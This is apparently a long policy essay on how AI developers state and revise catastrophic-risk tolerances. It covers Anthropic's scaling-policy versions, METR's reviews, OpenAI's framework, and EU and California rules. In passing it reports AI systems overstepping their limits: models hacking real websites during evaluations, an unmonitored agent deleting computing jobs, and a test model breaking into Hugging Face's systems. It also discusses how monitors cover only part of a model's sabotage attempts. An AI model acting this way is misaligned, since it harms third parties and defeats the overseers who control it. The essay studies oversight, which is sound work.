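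These percentages directly affect the unmitigated share. Anthropic argues that a model would have to make many attempts at sabotage and that monitors would probably catch at least one. If a monitor recognised every attempt it covered, which real monitors do not, 25 per cent coverage would give it a 94 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. With 0.2 per cent coverage, it would take about 350 attempts for the chance of catching at least one to reach 50 per cent.

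Past incidents give some reason to be sceptical about detection. Mowshowitz cites a set of evaluations in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when similar events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. In another case, an agent outside the monitoring system deleted many computing jobs, and staff were alerted only by the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

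A reader who turned the August assessment into a headroom figure would also have to add the risks it leaves out, each of which makes the total higher than the sum of the published parts. Anthropic does not count cyberattacks among its main threats, though they played a part in the new misalignment rating. The security measures against theft aren't designed to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. The misalignment section covers only present models and the ways they might corrupt their successors.

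### Eleven months without a filter

The upward revision for known chemical and biological weapons came from a mistake in the safeguards. Anthropic first released models with filters against dangerous biology requests in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate and label the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the August report.

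About 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered traffic, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later used another of its models to search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 transcripts that were not deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argues that a person would need weeks of repeated help to get much closer to a biological weapon.

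The search provides some reassurance, but it could find only material that was in the retained transcripts and that the searching model identified as dangerous. The argument about weeks of help is also less reassuring for a gap that lasted eleven months.

The gap was open when Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in February. Its report that month described real-time filters as one of the main protections for its most capable model, so any headroom calculated from the report would have counted safeguards that were partly switched off. No estimation method would have corrected this, because Anthropic was wrong about its own systems. Someone has to test whether each safeguard is running, instead of relying on the developer's description.

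### What METR found when it checked

METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it.

Part of the evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about the model's abilities. The lowest answer available was "under 50%", so a person who saw a 45 per cent chance and one who saw a 0.1 per cent chance would have given the same reply. Sixteen such replies would show that nobody thought the outcome more likely than not, but they would not show that the risk is very low. Anthropic questioned five of the staff again. Follow-up questions can clear up misunderstandings, but they can also push people towards the answer their employer expects,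 so a company should publish the replies from before and after the follow-up.

METR's verdict shows how verbal ratings can mislead. Two organisations can agree on "very low" for different reasons, and their agreement can make a weak argument look confirmed. If METR had given its own probability, readers could have seen how close the two organisations' views were.

The review also affected the assessment. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review, one of the section as it first received it and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It advises people to read the original. Publishing both was a good decision, because readers of a corrected report alone could not tell how strong the argument had been when Anthropic relied on it.

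Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's case for "low" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review, which they call relatively lightweight, solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up the outcome in much the same terms as the earlier review, saying that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

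The review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the date the report describes. If the risk doubled every four months, it would have grown by about three-quarters in that time. A review this late can improve the next report, but readers can't use it to determine whether the company is still within a limit.

Anthropic's policy sets stricter terms for a full external review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see every section with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But the policy requires this review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one in August. A company reporting headroom would need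 the review for every report, since the estimate matters most while the models are still below such a threshold.

### What European and Californian rules add

The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin, but signatories can measure it in capability instead of risk. They must define capability tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

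Suppose a developer decides that a score of 60 per cent on a hacking test would make a model too dangerous without new safeguards, and stops at 50 per cent to be safe. The AI Office would know that the margin was ten points, but not whether those points halved the risk or reduced it a hundredfold, unless the developer had also estimated the risk at each score. The public would probably know less, because the Code lets companies limit publication to summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and to cases where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

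California's SB 53 sets a better reporting timetable than most voluntary policies. Large developers must publish a framework that includes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment for internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This covers the months before release, when outsiders usually know least. But the summaries don't have to include a probability or a tolerance, and those about internal use are exempt from public records requests.

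The law does not require developers to declare a tolerance, and its penalties may even discourage them from doing so. The SaferAI researchers report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state could enforce a promise to keep risk below 1 in 10,000 much more easily than a promise to keep it "acceptable", so a cautious lawyer would probably advise a developer not to declare a tolerance.

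## How a developer could move the tolerance, and what would expose it

A developer whose risk exceeds its tolerance can make its models safer or change the tolerance. Suppose a company declares that it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. It estimates the combined risk of its five models at 2 in 10,000, so its headroom is 0.5. The table shows eight changes it could make without making any model safer.

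| Change | Example | New headroom | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the number | The limit becomes 5 in 10,000 | 2.5 | Restating past headroom under both limits |
| Set the limit after seeing the estimate | The limit is always twice the latest estimate | 2, whatever the risk | Lodging the limit with an outsider before the estimate begins |
| Change the unit | The limit applies to each model, and each poses a risk of 4 in 100,000 | 2.5 | Always printing the company's total |
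| Narrow the harm | Only events with more than 10,000 deaths count, and they are a tenth as likely | 5 | Reporting at fixed sizes of harm |
| Drop a category | Cyberattacks, 60 per cent of the risk, no longer count | 1.25 | Estimating the dropped category for another year |
| Count marginal risk only | Competitors' models would have caused 80 per cent of the harm anyway | 2.5 | Printing total risk alongside, with outside approval for the switch |
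| Choose another statistic | The median, a tenth of the mean, replaces the mean | 5 | Naming the statistic in the tolerance |
| Use undefined words | "Acceptable" replaces 1 in 10,000 | Nobody can calculate it | Asking an outside reviewer to apply the old wording |

Small changes are harder to notice. Suppose the company raised its limit by a quarter, dropped a category that made up a fifth of its risk, and then excluded a fifth of the remaining risk on the grounds that competitors would have caused it anyway. Each step would multiply its headroom by 1.25, and together they would nearly double it.

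An honest company could have a good reason for any of these changes. Outsiders can rarely establish the motive, but they can check how a change affected the company's position. Developers haven't declared numerical tolerances, so the evidence comes from changes to their capability thresholds and to limits they stated in words, mainly at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

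Anthropic logs the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached its ninth version in July 2026. These revisions affected its limits most.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Dropped a sixfold safety buffer, doubled the time between full assessments to six months, and added a threshold for AI research | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests, and nobody could predict the right buffer |
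| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard must stop | Too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the language of keeping risks below acceptable levels, replaced the research thresholds and removed some risk categories | One company's restraint may not make the world safer |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Specified that the research threshold means doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Readers had pointed out that the wording was unclear |
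| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the danger more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Excluded constant or slowing progress from the research threshold | The threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement |

In the year before Version 2.0, Anthropic missed some of its own requirements. It volunteered that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. In Version 2.0, it lengthened the interval and replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much a model's abilities might grow. Its reasons are plausible. But if a risk doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six, so a longer interval calls for a larger buffer, and Anthropic removed the buffer in the same revision.

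Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that dropped the phrase about "acceptable levels". Williams and Freund consider this the most worrying change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The phrase had no number attached, but it implied that Anthropic would pause if it judged the risk too high. Anthropic also moved its most demanding security standard, meant to stop states from stealing a model, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

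The rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, as well as references to cyber operations. Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have stopped thinking these risks were likely to end in catastrophe, and they point out that cyber operations had never been a formal category. Anthropic also added sabotage by its own models as a category and kept all its existing safeguards. A recalculation under both versions would have shown that the policy became stricter in one place and looser in several others.

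### One threshold, redefined three times

The threshold for automated research is the best test of whether a limit moved as a company approached it. Before February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

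On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

The timing doesn't prove that one event caused the other. A complete rewrite probably takes longer than two weeks, and Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 even though the threshold didn't yet require one. But the rewrite left a model that had been close to one limit a long way from the next, although no safeguard had changed.

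Version 3.1 then settled what "doubling" meant. In an example from the policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' gains in one, or 81-fold. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement alone, efficiency would rise ninefold while computing power still rose threefold. The combined gain would be 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of progress at the old pace. Version 3.1 doesn't count this as a crossing, though a reader who took the earlier wording to mean doubled research productivity might have.

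Version 3.4 also ruled out measuring the speedup against what would have happened without AI's help. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace without that help, but AI kept it at the former pace. By that measure AI has doubled progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed because the pace is constant. It argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and it wants the threshold to catch acceleration.

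This version took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date described in the August Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic stated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's confidential version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

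A figure of 1.97 is 1.5 per cent below the limit, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely, so the result depends on which statistic the developer uses. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a later METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold measures something slightly different from research speed, but the same problem applies. A company would be within the limit of 2 if it used the best estimate, but well over it if it used the upper end. The policy doesn't specify which to use.

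On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold by itself.

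The declaration is evidence that Anthropic did not keep redefining the threshold to avoid crossing it. But crossing it imposed fewer obligations on the company than it might have under the old policy. Anthropic now has to pursue plans such as logging all critical development work and trying ambitious security research, but it has not committed to the stronger protections it recommends to the industry unless others adopt them too. It is considering another revision of the policy, intended to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Because Anthropic would be writing that revision after declaring a limit crossed, comparing the two versions would be especially useful.

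### OpenAI's framework before and after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI wrote most of its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and published a second version in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It had also dropped a rule against releasing models rated above "medium" risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it made the changes to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most and to strengthen its requirements for reducing them.

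In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for leaving out persuasion, which was that the framework counted only "instantaneous or irremediable" harms. Under that rule, the framework could exclude a campaign of false messages that did its harm over a year, however severe the harm. He also objected that a company should track a danger long before it becomes severe. The category has since returned in OpenAI's governance framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, whose contents list harmful manipulation as one of four risk areas.

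The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not increase. Suppose OpenAI's models pose a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a competitor's unprotected model adds 5 in 10,000. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and its own risk doubled, the total would normally rise from 6 to 7 in 10,000, and the condition would forbid the change. But OpenAI could argue that the extra attackers using its models would otherwise have used the competitor's, so the total would stay at 6. Whether the condition constrains OpenAI therefore depends on an estimate that outsiders would struggle to check.

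In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It said its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described its new measures as part of a broader tightening rather than simply a reaction to the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company promised to involve outside organisations in the revision.

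Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI applied the existing framework against its own interest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated its new model Astra as the first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which required stronger safeguards. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described training without access to the live internet and safety reviews at each stage of development. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November.

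OpenAI has so far acted more strictly during the rewrite. It paused training, held back a model, and required monitoring that uses about 20 per cent more computing power. The breach had shown the need for monitoring, since nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. It is still unclear what the new text will permit. When a company takes months over a rewrite it has announced, readers can't tell which of its old limits it still intends to keep.

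It is also unclear who inside OpenAI would defend those limits. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Why a company might need to change its limit

A company can learn things that make an old limit look wrong. Anthropic planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. It later concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't justify the stronger safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. A company that had to keep every limit it no longer believed in would spend time and money on the wrong dangers.

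Anthropic's main defence of version 3.0 is that one company's restraint may not lower the total risk. Suppose five developers each pose a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, for a total of 5 in 10,000. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4 in 10,000. But if the other four hurry to take its customers and their risk rises by half, the total rises to 6 in 10,000. In this example, a pause increases the total risk if the other developers' risk rises by more than a quarter. Nobody has measured how competitors would respond, so the argument shows only that a pause could backfire.

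The second defence concerns the incentives a strict limit creates for the people who apply it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has explained the company's reasoning at length. As Williams and Freund summarise it, crossing a threshold under the old policy would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare one crossed.

Simple decision theory shows how large this effect could be. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, b the cost the company attaches to missing a real crossing, and c the cost it attaches to a false alarm. It will declare a crossing only if the expected cost of silence is higher, p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means:

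p > c / (b + c)

If a false alarm seems nine times as bad to the company as a missed crossing, it will stay silent until it is more than 90 per cent sure. If the two seem equally bad, it will declare a crossing at 50 per cent. Reducing the penalty can therefore make declarations more honest, and so can giving the decision to someone who doesn't bear the penalty.

The events of 2026 don't show how strong this incentive is. Anthropic declared its research threshold met less than nine months after reducing the consequences of meeting it, as Karnofsky's argument would predict. But OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed a threshold even though the declaration required more safeguards and followed weeks of paused work.

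Williams and Freund see three options for a company in Anthropic's position. It could keep its promise and pause, but it would then fall behind. It could keep the promise and use an escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think an honest account of a company's constraints is better than a promise it won't keep.

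The original policy did contain an escape clause, but it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. So readers who thought the promise to pause was unconditional had misread it, but Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

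### Whether a limit that moves is still a limit

Critics reply that people set a limit in advance because they expect to want to break it later. If a company raises its limit whenever its risk gets too high, it will make the same decisions as a company with no limit.

Nathan Calvin, in criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, lists version 3.0 among his reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, because it abandoned commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risk was low enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including delaying a model and filtering biology requests aggressively. These decisions are good evidence of Anthropic's general intentions, but an outsider can't tell from them whether it will keep to a particular limit when doing so would put it at a serious disadvantage.

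Williams and Freund reach a favourable conclusion but identify a more practical loss. A company would face public scrutiny, and perhaps a regulator, if it broke an explicit promise to pause, but it won't provoke the same reaction by admitting to unacceptable risk in a published report and then carrying on. They also worry that other developers, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

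The critics seem right about version 3.0's effect on the commitment. The argument about competition can justify exceeding a limit, but it doesn't require deleting the limit. If Anthropic had kept a statement of the highest risk it considers acceptable, readers could have seen whether, and by how much, the company later exceeded it.

A developer can have legitimate reasons to revise its tolerance, but one rough check for evasion is whether the revisions all go the same way. If new knowledge were equally likely to show that a limit was too strict or too loose, the chance that six revisions would all loosen it would be 1 in 64. Anthropic's record is mixed by this standard. Version 2.1 added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. But each of the three changes to the research threshold excluded something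 that a reader could previously have counted as crossing it.

### Rules that would expose a change

The most useful rule is to recalculate past headroom whenever the tolerance changes. Suppose the company at the start of this section last reported a risk of 5 in 100,000 and now raises its tolerance from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000.

| | Headroom under the old limit | Headroom under the new limit |
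|---|---|---|
| Last report, risk of 5 in 100,000 | 2 | 10 |
| This report, risk of 2 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Each column shows a fourfold fall in headroom. Without the recalculation, a reader would compare the old 2 with the new 2.5 and think the company had become slightly safer. The logarithmic formula for splitting a change in headroom gives the same answer as the table, but the table has only four numbers and is easier to read.

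The company should also keep a column for its original tolerance. If it raised the tolerance by 25% every six months, each report would show a modest change, but after five years the tolerance would be more than nine times the original.

The same table works for a change in the unit, the harm, the baseline or the statistic, if the company also calculates its estimate the old way. This takes almost no extra work when a company switches from a total to a figure for each model, because it already has the numbers. It takes more when the company drops a category, since someone has to keep estimating a risk that the company no longer thinks important. One more year of estimates still seems reasonable, and the extra entry will be short if the risk really is negligible.

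Recalculation can't detect a limit that the company chose after seeing its estimate, because the first published headroom already looks comfortable. To rule this out, the company would have to deposit the tolerance with a regulator or auditor before estimating the risk. It could also commit to a notice period for later increases in the limit, though reductions would need none. With six months' notice and risk that doubles every four months, a company whose headroom is below 2.8 when it announces an increase will cross the old limit before the new one applies. To avoid this with twelve months' notice, it would have to announce the increase while its headroom was still at least 8, when the change would look less like an attempt to escape a breach.

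A company might occasionally have a good reason to raise its limit immediately, for example to release a model that helps hospitals defend themselves against an ongoing attack. Someone outside management should have to approve such an exception. A board is better than the chief executive alone, but directors answer to the same investors who would lose money in a pause. An independent body with no financial interest in the release would be better still.

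Limits stated in words need a different check, because a company can change what it means by a word without editing the policy. Anthropic recommends that developers show that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1 per cent, raising it by a hundredth of its value adds 1 in 10,000, and raising it by a tenth adds 1 in 1,000. A company could change what it means by "significantly" from the first increase to the second, and comparing the policy's text before and after would show no difference.

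The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 has a similar gap. In a test of help with novel biological threats, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model hadn't crossed the relevant threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it. If the company doesn't answer before the next test, it could decide that the next score is also too low.

An outside reviewer could apply last year's policy to this year's models and check whether the company would have complied if it hadn't changed the wording. This check works even when neither version contains a number. Two reviewers may interpret the old wording differently, but publishing their disagreement would at least show that the wording was ambiguous.

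### What companies and laws required in late 2026

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences. The public can therefore see every change but may get no advance notice.

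The trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' risks, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy that contains this requirement. In principle, Anthropic could therefore remove the trust's veto without the trust's consent.

The August Risk Report had a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including the new research and weapons thresholds. A recalculation would fit naturally there. Anthropic already does something similar with its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed. Readers can see, for instance, that in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for finding weaknesses in its own filters, with a deadline of January 2027, and reported meeting it in October. An archive of old tolerances,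 with the current risk measured against each, would take little more work.

Anthropic must arrange an external review, public or private, whenever the trust requests one. Otherwise, its policy requires a review only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic thinks has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. In November, the company declared the threshold met because of its expectations for future models, but maintained that Mythos 5.2 had not met it, so it is unclear whether the declaration makes a full review compulsory for a report on today's models. In the plans for the threshold, Anthropic also promises a separate outside review of its progress on the related safeguards.

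Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether the procedures kept risk low. Its staff provide another check. Version 3.4 strengthened it by requiring Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report, but weakened it by requiring Anthropic to share the complete report with only 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. Fewer people can now notice if the public report leaves out something important.

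OpenAI's November account is looser about internal oversight. An internal advisory group "may" review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The governance framework is separate from the Preparedness Framework and has a section on how the company updates and approves the governance framework itself.

OpenAI has gone further in giving outsiders access. In November, it signed agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Depending on the evaluation, they can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

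Apollo's terms are fairly strong. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish something it learned only by talking to employees, and it can report if OpenAI refuses. However, the evaluators' tasks concern the behaviour of models and the quality of safeguards. Their work should improve the risk estimate, but nobody has asked them to check whether OpenAI has moved its limits.

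California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which exposes the change only after the company has made it. The law's fines for violating a framework give a developer a reason to amend it before a breach rather than explain the breach afterwards. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, so a state may act on harm even without a numerical limit to enforce.

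The EU's Code of Practice requires a log of changes, but the log goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Neither set of rules requires a developer to calculate its old position under its new limit, or to wait before a looser limit takes effect.

If a regulator set the tolerance, a developer couldn't raise the number or choose it late. To prevent the other changes, the regulator would also have to specify the unit, the harm, the categories, the baseline and the statistic. SB 53 already fixes the size of the harm, so a developer can't use a narrower definition of catastrophe when reporting to California, even if its own policy does.

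Company leaders have begun to ask for shared limits. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed common capability thresholds that no developer could pass without showing that it had adequate safeguards. The industry could adjust these thresholds as its confidence in safety techniques grew.

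That flexibility brings back the original difficulty unless someone outside the industry judges when confidence has grown enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play. The proposed measure combines perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

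## Whether headroom should be the central measure

The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November are capability thresholds, and so are most of the limits developers already use. Anyone who wants a self-assessment to lead with headroom instead has to defend four premises:

1. A company that trains or releases a model accepts some risk of catastrophe, whether or not it says how much.
2. If the company states the risk it accepts, other people can criticise it.
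3. The distance between the accepted risk and the estimated risk shows a deterioration before the company breaches its limit.
4. A common measure lets readers compare dangers, years and companies.

### Objections to the premises

A decision to release a model may not imply any particular accepted risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company releasing a system could be accepting, for example, a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. A company that never estimated the increase hasn't chosen that figure, just as a commuter hasn't chosen a probability of dying on the way to work, but its choices still put bounds on the risk it accepts. If its directors would refuse to release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe but would release one with a 1 in 100,000 chance, their limit lies somewhere in between, and a few more questions would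 narrow the range. If their answers contradict one another, they learn that they don't have a consistent limit.

A company could also argue that the risk is not its own, because AI models, like electricity, have many uses, and nobody expects a power company to prevent every harm its customers cause. Koessler and colleagues call this a valid concern, but one that can be addressed by specifying which consequences count toward the tolerance. They think limits on developers are especially justified when a single event could do large-scale harm and no other company, such as one that built a product on the model, could be held accountable.

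The benefit of outside criticism is also doubtful. A declared limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and a number can make a convenient result look more credible. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about different stages of an attack, which for a biological weapon means how much AI helps with the idea, the materials, the production of larger quantities, the preparation and the release. Someone who sees only one stage can't easily tell which answer would bring the total below the limit.

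People don't need technical knowledge to criticise a tolerance. A member of parliament can object that a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death is too high, but few could argue that a model should score at most 50 per cent on a hacking test rather than 60.

The early warning looks fragile because the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If so, a fall in headroom from 10 to 5 might mean nothing. But the trend can be more reliable than the level. Suppose the company's method always gives k times the true risk R. Its headroom is then T/(kR), which is wrong by a factor of k, but the change between two reports is:

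(T/kR₂) ÷ (T/kR₁) = R₁/R₂

An error in estimating risk cancels out when two reports are compared, provided it is the same in both. A company that underestimates its risk tenfold in each report has much less headroom than it thinks, but it still shows correctly that the risk has doubled. If a new model recognises tests that the old one didn't, the error changes, and the estimate may fall while the risk rises. Headroom is therefore a better warning of familiar dangers that grow than of new ones.

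The case for headroom is currently weakest on comparison between companies, because they define catastrophe differently. Capability thresholds are closer to being a common measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) examined the biological thresholds of six member companies and found that they were slight variations on a single threshold. Each company asks whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources.

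That agreement is weaker than it appears, because the companies describe the help in vague terms such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this ambiguity may make it hard to compare them reliably. Capability thresholds also don't show which danger is larger. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company may inadvertently set its thresholds for different abilities at different levels of risk. If its biological threshold allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000 and its cyber threshold allowed 1 in 1,000, the company would probably do more good by spending its next safety budget on preventing cyberattacks, but it couldn't learn this from the thresholds.

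Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates alone would reveal the difference, so this is not by itself an argument for declaring a tolerance. The tolerance adds a reason to act on the estimates. Readers could also compare companies, but only if every developer reported its risk of the same event.

### Guiding a decision or making it

A company can use a risk tolerance directly or indirectly. To use it directly, the company estimates the risk before a major decision and compares the estimate with the tolerance. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. Most industries that have risk tolerances use them this way. To use it indirectly, the company uses the tolerance to help set its capability thresholds, then tests its models against them.

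Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk tolerances indirectly, to help set capability thresholds, and say companies may also compare risk estimates with the tolerances directly. In both cases, the tolerance should not be the only basis for the decision. A company setting capability thresholds should also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having backup safeguards. A risk estimate above the tolerance could trigger further checks without automatically blocking a release.

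Their main reason is that the results of capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Risk is hard to estimate partly because there have been few past incidents and the necessary information is divided between companies and governments, so neither can make a good estimate alone. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and weaknesses in society's defences.

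They still see a role for direct use because capability thresholds can be wrong or become outdated. Suppose a company set its hacking threshold when most hospitals had secure backups, and someone later discovered a serious flaw in the backup software. A model with the same test score could now do much more damage, so headroom would fall even though the model was no closer to the capability threshold.

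The Frontier Model Forum reaches a similar view for biological risks. It says risk thresholds measure risk directly but are hard to apply reliably, because estimates of future risk are complex and uncertain. It calls capability thresholds "a compelling compromise" because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better proxy for it than the computing power used in training. The Forum's members are developers that already use capability thresholds, so its support for them is unsurprising, but Koessler and colleagues give much the same reasons.

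Determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is easier than measuring headroom, but it is still difficult. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the biological threshold, and it says nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model required them.

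These objections to risk estimates are persuasive against letting headroom alone decide whether a model is released, but much weaker against putting headroom at the top of a report. A company that uses its tolerance indirectly must already have estimated the risk of a model at each capability threshold, with the safeguards it requires there. It could publish those estimates and still base its decisions on the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues would rely more on risk tolerances as estimates improve, and publishing the estimates would help people judge whether they have improved.

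### Three alternatives

A self-assessment could instead centre on the distance to a capability threshold, a structured argument that the system is safe, or marginal risk.

| Measure | What it measures | Evidence needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | How far the estimated risk is below the most the company accepts | Tests, incidents, expert estimates and a risk model that connects them | A poor estimate looks precise |
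| Distance to a capability threshold | How much more capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards | Tests of the model | It leaves out attackers, defences and safeguards |
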